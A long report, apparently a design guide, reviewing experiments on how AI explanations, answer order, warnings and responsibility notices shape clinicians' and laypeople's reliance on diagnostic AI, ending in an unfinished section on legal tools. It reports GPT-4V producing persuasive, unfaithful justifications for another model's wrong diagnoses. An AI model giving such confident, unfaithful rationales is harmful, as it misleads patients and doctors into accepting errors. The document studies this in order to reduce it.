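A reader will notice that the D-dimer is missing from a list of evidence only if they know that the test matters. An experienced emergency doctor would know, but a medical student might not, and the patient almost certainly wouldn't. A convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis may therefore mislead some readers much more than others. Most experiments on this question changed the content of the display, by adding an explanation or making the advice wrong. One also changed the timing, but none changed only the label.

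*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested researchers' hope that explanations would expose a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients were in respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray the AI had used, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not significantly smaller. The heat maps could have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but most clinicians don't seem to have read them that way. Written explanations are easier to follow than heat maps, which could make them easier to check or just more persuasive.

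### Skin diagnoses by laypeople and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 laypeople each classified 12 photographs as showing melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was wrong about two of the 12.

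All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
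| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right, 4.8 points more than the prediction alone, and the largest loss when it was wrong, 6.5 points more. At those rates, laypeople would do better with the written explanation than with the prediction alone only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on average. The overall differences between the four displays weren't statistically significant, but written explanations did significantly increase the loss from wrong predictions.

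A separate image model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and asked for the reasons, with no option to disagree, so its explanations could not have been faithful to the image model's reasoning except by luck. When the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often relied on ambiguous ones, which a layperson would struggle to judge.

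Poor explanations could still be persuasive. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, a poor written explanation helped laypeople about 12 points more than a poor heat map did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible skin diseases in order of likelihood, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. They put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases on their own, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published gains as 25.8 points with the prediction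 alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Experience probably helped the physicians, whom Xu, Hu and colleagues call "resilient", but they were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also wouldn't change if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists.

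The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, they put the right disease first in about a third of cases, so when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time. Many seem to have listed it second or third, because the share of lists that included the right disease rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Some of their resistance to wrong answers may just reflect reluctance to put any AI answer first.

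The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and classed more of them as "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. However, people can meet this definition without following the AI. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of identifying each disease. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, she will miss both 78% of the time and count as deferential. Students probably recognised fewer of the diseases, so part of the difference between the groups may come from students knowing less rather than being more willing to defer.

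Even so, knowledge could plausibly protect people from wrong advice. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Written explanations also seem to have helped physicians recognise when they might be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. An unsure doctor can order a test or call a dermatologist, so this could help even if accuracy doesn't improve. But almost everyone was wrong without AI, so there was little variation in accuracy for confidence to correlate with.

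### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu, Hu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In half of the conditions, participants saw it only after giving their own answer. In the others, they saw it from the start, then reconsidered their answer after it had disappeared.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but people may have been more deferential when the AI's advice came first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher in that order. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, about 19 in each on average, so this difference comes from a handful of people. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 points and not statistically significant. News accounts of the study overstate how certain the effect of order is.

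### What explanations did for 257 medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on readers whose expertise fell between that of these two groups. They recruited 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. About half also saw an explanation.

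GPT-4o was correct about 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions in an earlier test. In the table, accuracy is the average share of points that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| Students | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
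| First choice was right | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| First choice was wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The average effect was therefore

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

With a less accurate AI, the gain would shrink. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would stop helping at the accuracy *p* where

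6.3 × *p* = 4.9 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%.

A hospital shouldn't use 44% as a safety threshold, because the effects of explanations would probably change with the AI's accuracy. A weaker AI would make mistakes on easier questions, where more students start with the right answer. When the AI was wrong, students who started with the right answer lost 14.4 points from the explanation, while students who were already wrong lost only 1.3. But users might learn to distrust a tool that was often wrong, which would reduce both the gains and the losses.

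The break-even point also depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a doctor's first choice is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, and explanations affect her as they affected the students. When the AI is right, she gains about 1.9 points, since she rarely needs correcting. When it is wrong, she loses about 13.1. Explanations would help her on average only if the AI were right more than about 87% of the time. Experienced doctors may stick to a correct first choice more firmly than students do, which would lower this figure. But a hospital can't assume that explanations that help its students will also help its consultants.

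An average gain can also hide serious harm. If the changes in points translated directly into prescriptions, then for every 1,000 patients, explanations would lead students to choose the right drug for about 46 more patients when the AI was right and about 13 fewer when it was wrong. Explanations would be harmful overall if losing the right drug did more than three and a half times as much harm as gaining it did good. The average counts failing to prescribe a blood thinner for a clot, which could kill the patient, the same as prescribing a slightly less effective cholesterol drug.

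Explanations also made students more certain of their answers. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly among the drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug). When the AI was wrong, certainty averaged 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong drug has less reason to check with the pharmacist.

### Percentages and selective explanations

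Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty as percentages amplifies the harm its explanations do when it is wrong. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw GPT-4o's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with percentages and by 3.1 with a single drug.

The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the two losses is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages with an explanation also gave the right drug 11.6% of their points, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single drug with an explanation. But the percentages came with a list of two drugs, which could include the right one in second place. When the AI was right, students who saw percentages with an explanation did worse,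 giving the right drug 91.7% of their points, compared with 95.6% for those who saw a single drug with an explanation.

Khanna and colleagues also propose giving explanations only to less competent users. They estimate a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone. But 4.7 points appears to be the gain among the less competent half. Averaged over all users, the gain would be about 2.3 points, less than from showing explanations to everyone, because the more competent half also gained a little from them.

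The argument for selective explanations is stronger if wrong answers are especially harmful. Students who were relatively competent but unsure of their answers gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. The group was small and its results were uncertain, but these students resemble careful junior doctors, who often have the right diagnosis but can be talked out of it.

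The paper's other proposal is to show explanations only when the AI is confident. In this experiment, GPT-4o's confidence was almost useless for deciding which explanations to show, because the model answered about 74.4% of the questions that passed the confidence threshold correctly, compared with 73.4% of all questions.

### When researchers plant the errors

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to correct AI explanations, misleading ones or no AI help. The test was 25 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, but correct ones didn't significantly improve it. Students who saw misleading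 explanations were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The lack of benefit is surprising because Khanna and colleagues found that correct explanations helped students even when the comparison group saw the AI's answer. Teng and colleagues had about 37 students in each group, so they may have missed a modest gain. Their students were also less advanced and may not have known enough to apply a correct explanation. Their comparison group had no AI help, so the result combines the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation.

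*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 qualified doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

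After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered doctors' diagnostic scores by 14.0 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. Doctors' top diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases when they were given the flawed recommendations and in 90.5% when they were given the error-free ones.

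This is good evidence that doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. But no group saw the same wrong diagnosis without supporting text, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the explanations. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The same researchers later tested whether behavioural prompts could reduce the problem.

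### Why the studies disagree

Expertise explains some of the differences. The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* also included less experienced radiologists. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced. The very experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy, though they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

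By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that when physicians diagnosed ear infections from photographs of eardrums, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. An experienced doctor may do better with a common ear infection than with a mammogram that is hard to classify, so job titles and years of practice only roughly predict who can resist a wrong answer.

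The difficulty of the task also affects what a study can detect. Laypeople got 69.7% of the skin photographs right without help, so wrong predictions could change many correct answers to wrong ones. The primary care physicians had far fewer correct answers to lose. An explanation also can't add much for people who already know the answer, like the students whose first choice matched the AI's correct one. It is hard to interpret a finding that explanations "didn't harm physicians" without knowing how accurate the physicians were before they saw the explanations.

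The studies also used different kinds of bad explanation. Khanna and colleagues used GPT-4o's own mistakes, while Teng and colleagues used text meant to be misleading but plausible. Deliberate errors may be more convincing or easier to spot than those a tool makes in practice. The skin explanations came from a model that had to defend another model's diagnosis. None of these results gives a hospital a reliable estimate of the harm from its own tool's mistakes.

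Finally, readers differed in how well they could check what they read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The physicians looking at skin photographs couldn't examine the patients or ask how long a rash had been there. The doctors in Pakistan could use other resources and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. They may not have looked anything up, since readers have little reason to check an answer that is confident and coherent.

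### Which explanations to show

These experiments don't justify adding a written argument to every answer shown to experienced doctors. Physicians diagnosing skin diseases did at least as well with the AI's prediction alone as with an added explanation, and in the experiment with medical students, readers who already had the right answer gained almost nothing from explanations. This is another reason to show experienced doctors the findings they can check, without a paragraph connecting them.

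Specialists may benefit from explanations that refer to things they can see for themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. But while 34 of them did better with the explanations, 20 did worse, so even a well-designed explanation won't help every specialist.

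Students and junior doctors have more to gain from explanations, provided the tool is accurate. If the effects Khanna and colleagues found held for a tool that was right 90% of the time, explanations would add about 5.2 points on average, but they would still make the 10% of answers that were wrong harder to reject. A hospital could show explanations to juniors when a senior doctor will review the decision, but the senior doctor should examine the patient's findings before reading the explanation. Otherwise the same explanation could mislead them both.

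For patients, a fluent explanation of an unconfirmed diagnosis is the riskiest of these displays. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest showing laypeople similar images instead, to encourage comparison. When the AI was wrong, those images did less harm than written explanations but more than the prediction alone. If the woman with the suspected clot can read the tool's output on her phone, it should show which tests are pending and that a doctor has not yet confirmed the diagnosis.

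Whoever the reader is, a vendor that asks one model to justify another model's answer should let it disagree. GPT-4V could have had the option to reply that the photograph didn't clearly support melanoma. The experiments didn't test whether that option would help, but without it the software will produce an argument for every wrong diagnosis it receives.

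## Set the order of steps, the warnings and the notices of responsibility

A designer can ask a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing the tool's answer, warn her that the tool makes mistakes, or remind her who is responsible for the decision. If she writes "pneumonia" before the screen displays "Pulmonary embolism likely", she has to choose between them, but if she sees the tool's answer first, she may never think of pneumonia. A vendor that can't show what produced the answer can still take any of these three steps, because none of them needs a faithful rationale.

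### Ask for the doctor's view first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and a comparison with their own, and kept or revised their answers.

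| How physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with either order than with ordinary references. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

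That is a weak argument for putting the AI first, because physicians could have done well just by copying it. The researchers planted no errors, and the scores don't show which order would have protected a patient from a wrong answer.

Asking physicians for their own answer first also gives the hospital a record of what the AI changed. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians read the AI's analysis. The same count is impossible for the other group, because those physicians gave no earlier answer.

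The trial also exposed a problem with pasting physicians' first answers into the AI. The researchers had told the model to disregard those answers, but they sometimes influenced its list anyway. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had pasted them in first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The 3% is hard to explain, since those physicians had read the AI's list before writing theirs, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much.

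In the clot case, a doctor who typed "probably a clot" might get back "Pulmonary embolism likely" and take it as a second opinion, even though her own guess had been a hint to the model, like the triage doctor's order for a lung scan. The vendor should store her first answer where the model can't read it, which is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they answered first (688 seconds against 631), although this difference was not statistically significant either. An emergency department may reasonably decide that some patients can't wait the extra minute.

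Other experiments give only modest support for answering first. In the skin-disease experiment, the effect of the order was uncertain. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning drew people towards the AI even after they had decided for themselves.

### What forcing people to think has achieved

Designers call a step that interrupts quick judgement a "cognitive forcing function". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 online participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

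Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The experiment changed the timing and kept the explanation the same, but some participants who saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence when it was low.

| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing step |
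|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance on this part of the task, but participants still did much worse on these meals than people without AI, and they gained almost nothing overall. They apparently missed some good advice too. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately.

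The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer an independent first answer to a delay. Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing steps (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task more difficult.

*To Trust or to Think* warns that the benefits of forcing steps went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought. But when the AI was wrong, the gain in finding the ingredient was 21 points among those people and 17 among the rest. The difference was clearer when participants also had to choose the best replacement. A hospital shouldn't assume that forcing steps work only for its most reflective doctors.

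It also shouldn't assume that forcing steps always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the doctor has to search a long record to settle a disagreement with the tool, making her pause may not be enough.

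An AI system can also give doctors confirmed examples to compare with a patient's image. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 physicians chest X-rays with an AI's diagnosis. For some X-rays, the display added four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The physicians were meant to make the comparison before accepting the AI's answer. The added images changed the content of the display but not the order of steps.

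When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the example images and 64% with the diagnosis alone, a small difference given the wide margins of error. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with either display and 24% without AI. Solomon and colleagues take these low, similar figures as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise. But the X-rays may have been hard to diagnose, and the comparison doesn't show how many physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

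All four images illustrated the diagnosis the AI had chosen. Examples of the closest alternative diagnosis might help a physician notice a mistake, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't measure time or effort, so a hospital can't tell from the study how much the comparison would add to a busy radiologist's workload.

### Tell people how often the AI is wrong

A warning takes less effort than an extra step. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings with students and online volunteers who pretended to be doctors. They classified pictures of tissue by whether there were more dark or light cells. The AI was right for 50 of 60 pictures but always wrong for one mixture of colours. Afterwards the researchers switched the AI off and gave participants more pictures to classify without it.

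In the first experiment, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
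|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The results of the first experiment fit this advice, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't statistically significant at any stage. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people who saw no figure, and only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. In that experiment, the messages didn't make people noticeably worse at classifying the other pictures.

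The general warning is less dependable. It nearly halved errors in the second experiment but had little effect in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants there still made eight times as many errors as people working alone, even though the task was easy and the right answer was visible in every picture. Clinicians making a diagnosis have much less to guide them than these participants had.

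Knowing the error rate also didn't stop people from following bad advice. A doctor can use an average to judge how often to doubt the tool, but not to identify which advice is wrong. In the first experiment, people who had seen no figure estimated afterwards that 22.3% of the AI's advice was wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true rate of 16.7%, yet they made the most errors.

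### Warn about the particular case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested a warning that changed with the case. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All had training in using AI, at least ten hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

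One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw a prompt with two parts:

- **A general figure.** This was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which the researchers included to set physicians' expectations.
- **A rating of this recommendation.** This was a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points in the same researchers' earlier trial. If the errors had a similar effect here, the prompt reversed about half of it.

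The researchers describe the prompt as a way to preserve clinical judgement. But the traffic light gave physicians new information by showing which recommendations other models doubted. A physician who knew nothing about the disease could have scored better by distrusting every recommendation with a bad rating. The trial tested both parts of the prompt together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing.

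A hospital might get less benefit from the same design. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models can make the same mistake. If the woman's record includes the order for a lung scan, it could bias all three checking models as well as the clot tool, and the doctor would see a reassuring green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The vendor should test the light on the tool's own past mistakes and report how many it marked green.

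### Don't count on doctors to learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that doctors who use a tool for months will discover its weaknesses without being warned about them. In two experiments, physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

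The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each label.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (105 physicians): treated | 89% | 56% | |
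| First experiment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment (118 physicians): treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Only the first experiment measured how much they trusted AI, and that trust made no clear difference to whom they treated.

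By treating most of their patients, the physicians made it harder to judge whether the treatment worked. In the second experiment, an average physician treated about 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The treatment seems effective unless she also notices that four or five of the six or seven untreated patients recovered. A doctor who gives a blood thinner whenever the tool suggests a clot will likewise have few untreated patients for comparison.

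Real doctors know more about their patients than a label, and these physicians had some reason to defer to an AI about a disease they had never heard of. Vinas and colleagues also didn't test a group that got the same labels from a human expert or a group that got no labels, so the results don't show that the AI made learning harder. But outcomes in a hospital take longer to appear and are less clear than in the study. The hospital should collect the tool's mistakes and show them to its doctors, who probably won't see the pattern from their own cases.

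### Say who is responsible

A notice of responsibility is meant to make the doctor check more carefully by telling her that the decision is hers. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) tested this, analysing results from 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the system offered the physician a chance to revise the first one.

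Three of the groups read a statement about how clinicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility and saw a matching prompt as they worked through the cases.

| Notice | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility notice that varied with the case | 71.7% | 0.040 |

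Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Telling them that responsibility was equal may have reduced their accuracy, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The varying notice improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in eight cases.

Liu and Wu don't quote the varying notice, but they write that it appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. Their protocol in the trial registry ISRCTN describes it as "dynamically prompting responsibility at key decision points". The prompts were also meant to guide physicians as they confirmed their final decision. So the notice both assigned responsibility and drew attention to a disagreement when the physician could act on it. A prompt that didn't mention responsibility, such as "You and the AI disagree. Check the chart before you decide", might have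 worked just as well. The experiment had no group with such a prompt, so a hospital can't tell which part of the notice helped.

The other results don't settle the matter. Physicians with the varying notice and those with equal responsibility both changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, at rates that didn't differ significantly from each other. Yet those with the varying notice ended up more accurate, while those with equal responsibility apparently ended up less accurate. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. They also don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, which would help show whether the varying notice made physicians better at judging its advice or just more willing to take it.

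The confidence scores probably compare each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. If physicians were generally overconfident, average confidence was about 76% with the varying notice, 74% with no notice and 88% with equal responsibility. The varying notice would then have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making physicians more accurate rather than more cautious. The equal-responsibility group would have been the most confident and the least accurate.

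With only 24 physicians in a group, a few unusually good or bad diagnosticians can move the average noticeably. The confidence interval for the varying notice runs from 4.3 to 20.7 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the estimated 12.5. The physicians also knew which notice they had, which is unavoidable when testing a notice. They may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see from a prompt that appeared at every disagreement, and tried harder than they would on an ordinary shift. The analyst didn't know which group was which, but that doesn't remove this problem.

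A prompt triggered by disagreement also misses errors that the physician and the AI share, and this would remain true even if a larger trial confirmed the result. When the two agreed, the system moved on to the next case. If the emergency doctor and the tool both suspect a clot when the woman has pneumonia, the doctor gets no prompt.

### A sequence of screens

No experiment has tested all of these steps together. For the clot tool, a reasonable sequence to try would be:

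1. **The record without the AI's answer.** The doctor enters her leading diagnosis, one alternative and how sure she is. This should take a few seconds, and the model shouldn't see the entry. For patients who can't wait, the hospital should skip this screen.
2. **The tool's answer and the findings.** The screen displays "Pulmonary embolism likely", the findings for and against a clot, and any missing results. It also states how often the tool has been wrong about similar patients at this hospital, for example "Wrong for about 1 in 10".
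3. **A prompt about the disagreement, if there is one.** It should name both diagnoses and a finding that helps to decide between them: "You entered pneumonia. The tool suggests a clot. Her D-dimer was normal." The X-ray should open with one click. The doctor then keeps or changes her diagnosis and gives a short reason.
4. **An occasional prompt when they agree.** For a small random sample of patients, the screen asks the doctor to check one finding that doesn't fit the shared diagnosis.
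5. **Confirmation.** A plain line such as "You are making the final decision" is enough. Liu and Wu's results give no reason to expect much from it, and they are a reason to avoid telling doctors that they share responsibility equally with the AI. The system saves the first and final diagnoses.

If the hospital has room for only one prompt, the third screen is the most important to keep. It appears only when there is something to resolve, and it gives the doctor a reason to stop and a fact to check.

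### When prompts become routine clicks

A prompt that works in a one-hour experiment may stop working after a few hundred patients. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts and similar tools, used in ordinary health records without AI, that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older patients with diabetes. A pilot in two clinics improved adherence by about five percentage points, but the larger randomised trial found no benefit. Liu and Wu likewise warn that repeated alerts could make their notice less effective.

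The hospital can look for these signs in the tool's own records:

- Doctors close the prompt faster than anyone could read it.
- They enter the same first diagnosis for most patients, or leave the alternative blank.
- Their reasons for keeping or changing a diagnosis are single letters or copied phrases.
- They rarely open the X-ray or test result that the prompt mentions.
- They switch to the tool's answer about as often when it later proves wrong as when it proves right.

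The last sign matters most, because a fast click can come from an expert who already knows the answer. A doctor who reads every prompt slowly and still adopts the tool's mistakes gets no protection from the prompts.

Adding more prompts is unlikely to help. *To Trust or to Think* suggests using the strongest forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A hospital could start by removing the prompts that almost never change a diagnosis, then check whether doctors spend longer on the rest.

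## Fit the framing to legal research and drafting

A lawyer can check much of an AI tool's output from her desk. If a contract-review tool displays "Clause 14 is unenforceable" and cites a case, she can read the case. An emergency doctor cannot look up whether her patient has a clot. Lawyers also tend to have hours or days to decide, though a filing deadline can cut that to minutes.

An unfaithful rationale does less harm in a legal brief than in a diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of the reasons given for it, but a brief consists of reasons, and a court assesses them without asking how the lawyer arrived at them. Suppose a partner's note in the file reads "clause 14 unenforceable", and the model argues for that conclusion because of the note. The lawyer can still use the argument if it is sound. But if the client wants to know her chances of winning, the lawyer needs an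 independent assessment, and the model has only repeated the partner's view.

Mistakes can be harder to identify in law than in medicine because many legal questions have no single right answer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judges' decisions, concentrates on risk scores for bail and sentencing partly because the correctness of a legal opinion is hard to measure. A language model's first draft also looks finished, with headings, citations and a confident tone. Martin (2026) argues that such a draft anchors a lawyer's judgement before she has started thinking. This claim is plausible, but it is an opinion from *The AI Law Professor*, a column for the legal AI vendor Thomson Reuters.

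The main trials of AI in legal work don't directly test the effect of framing. They recruited law students, not practising lawyers, and compared different tools or stages of use rather than different labels on the same text.

### Tools with and without linked sources

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

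*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools on upper-level law students. Vincent AI searches a legal database and bases its answer on what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem at length before answering but has no legal database. Students completed six tasks with one of these tools or with no AI. The tasks included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). The first version of the study had 127 students at two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, and the published version had 137, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*.

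| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | Significantly better than without AI | Significantly better than without AI, with deeper analysis |
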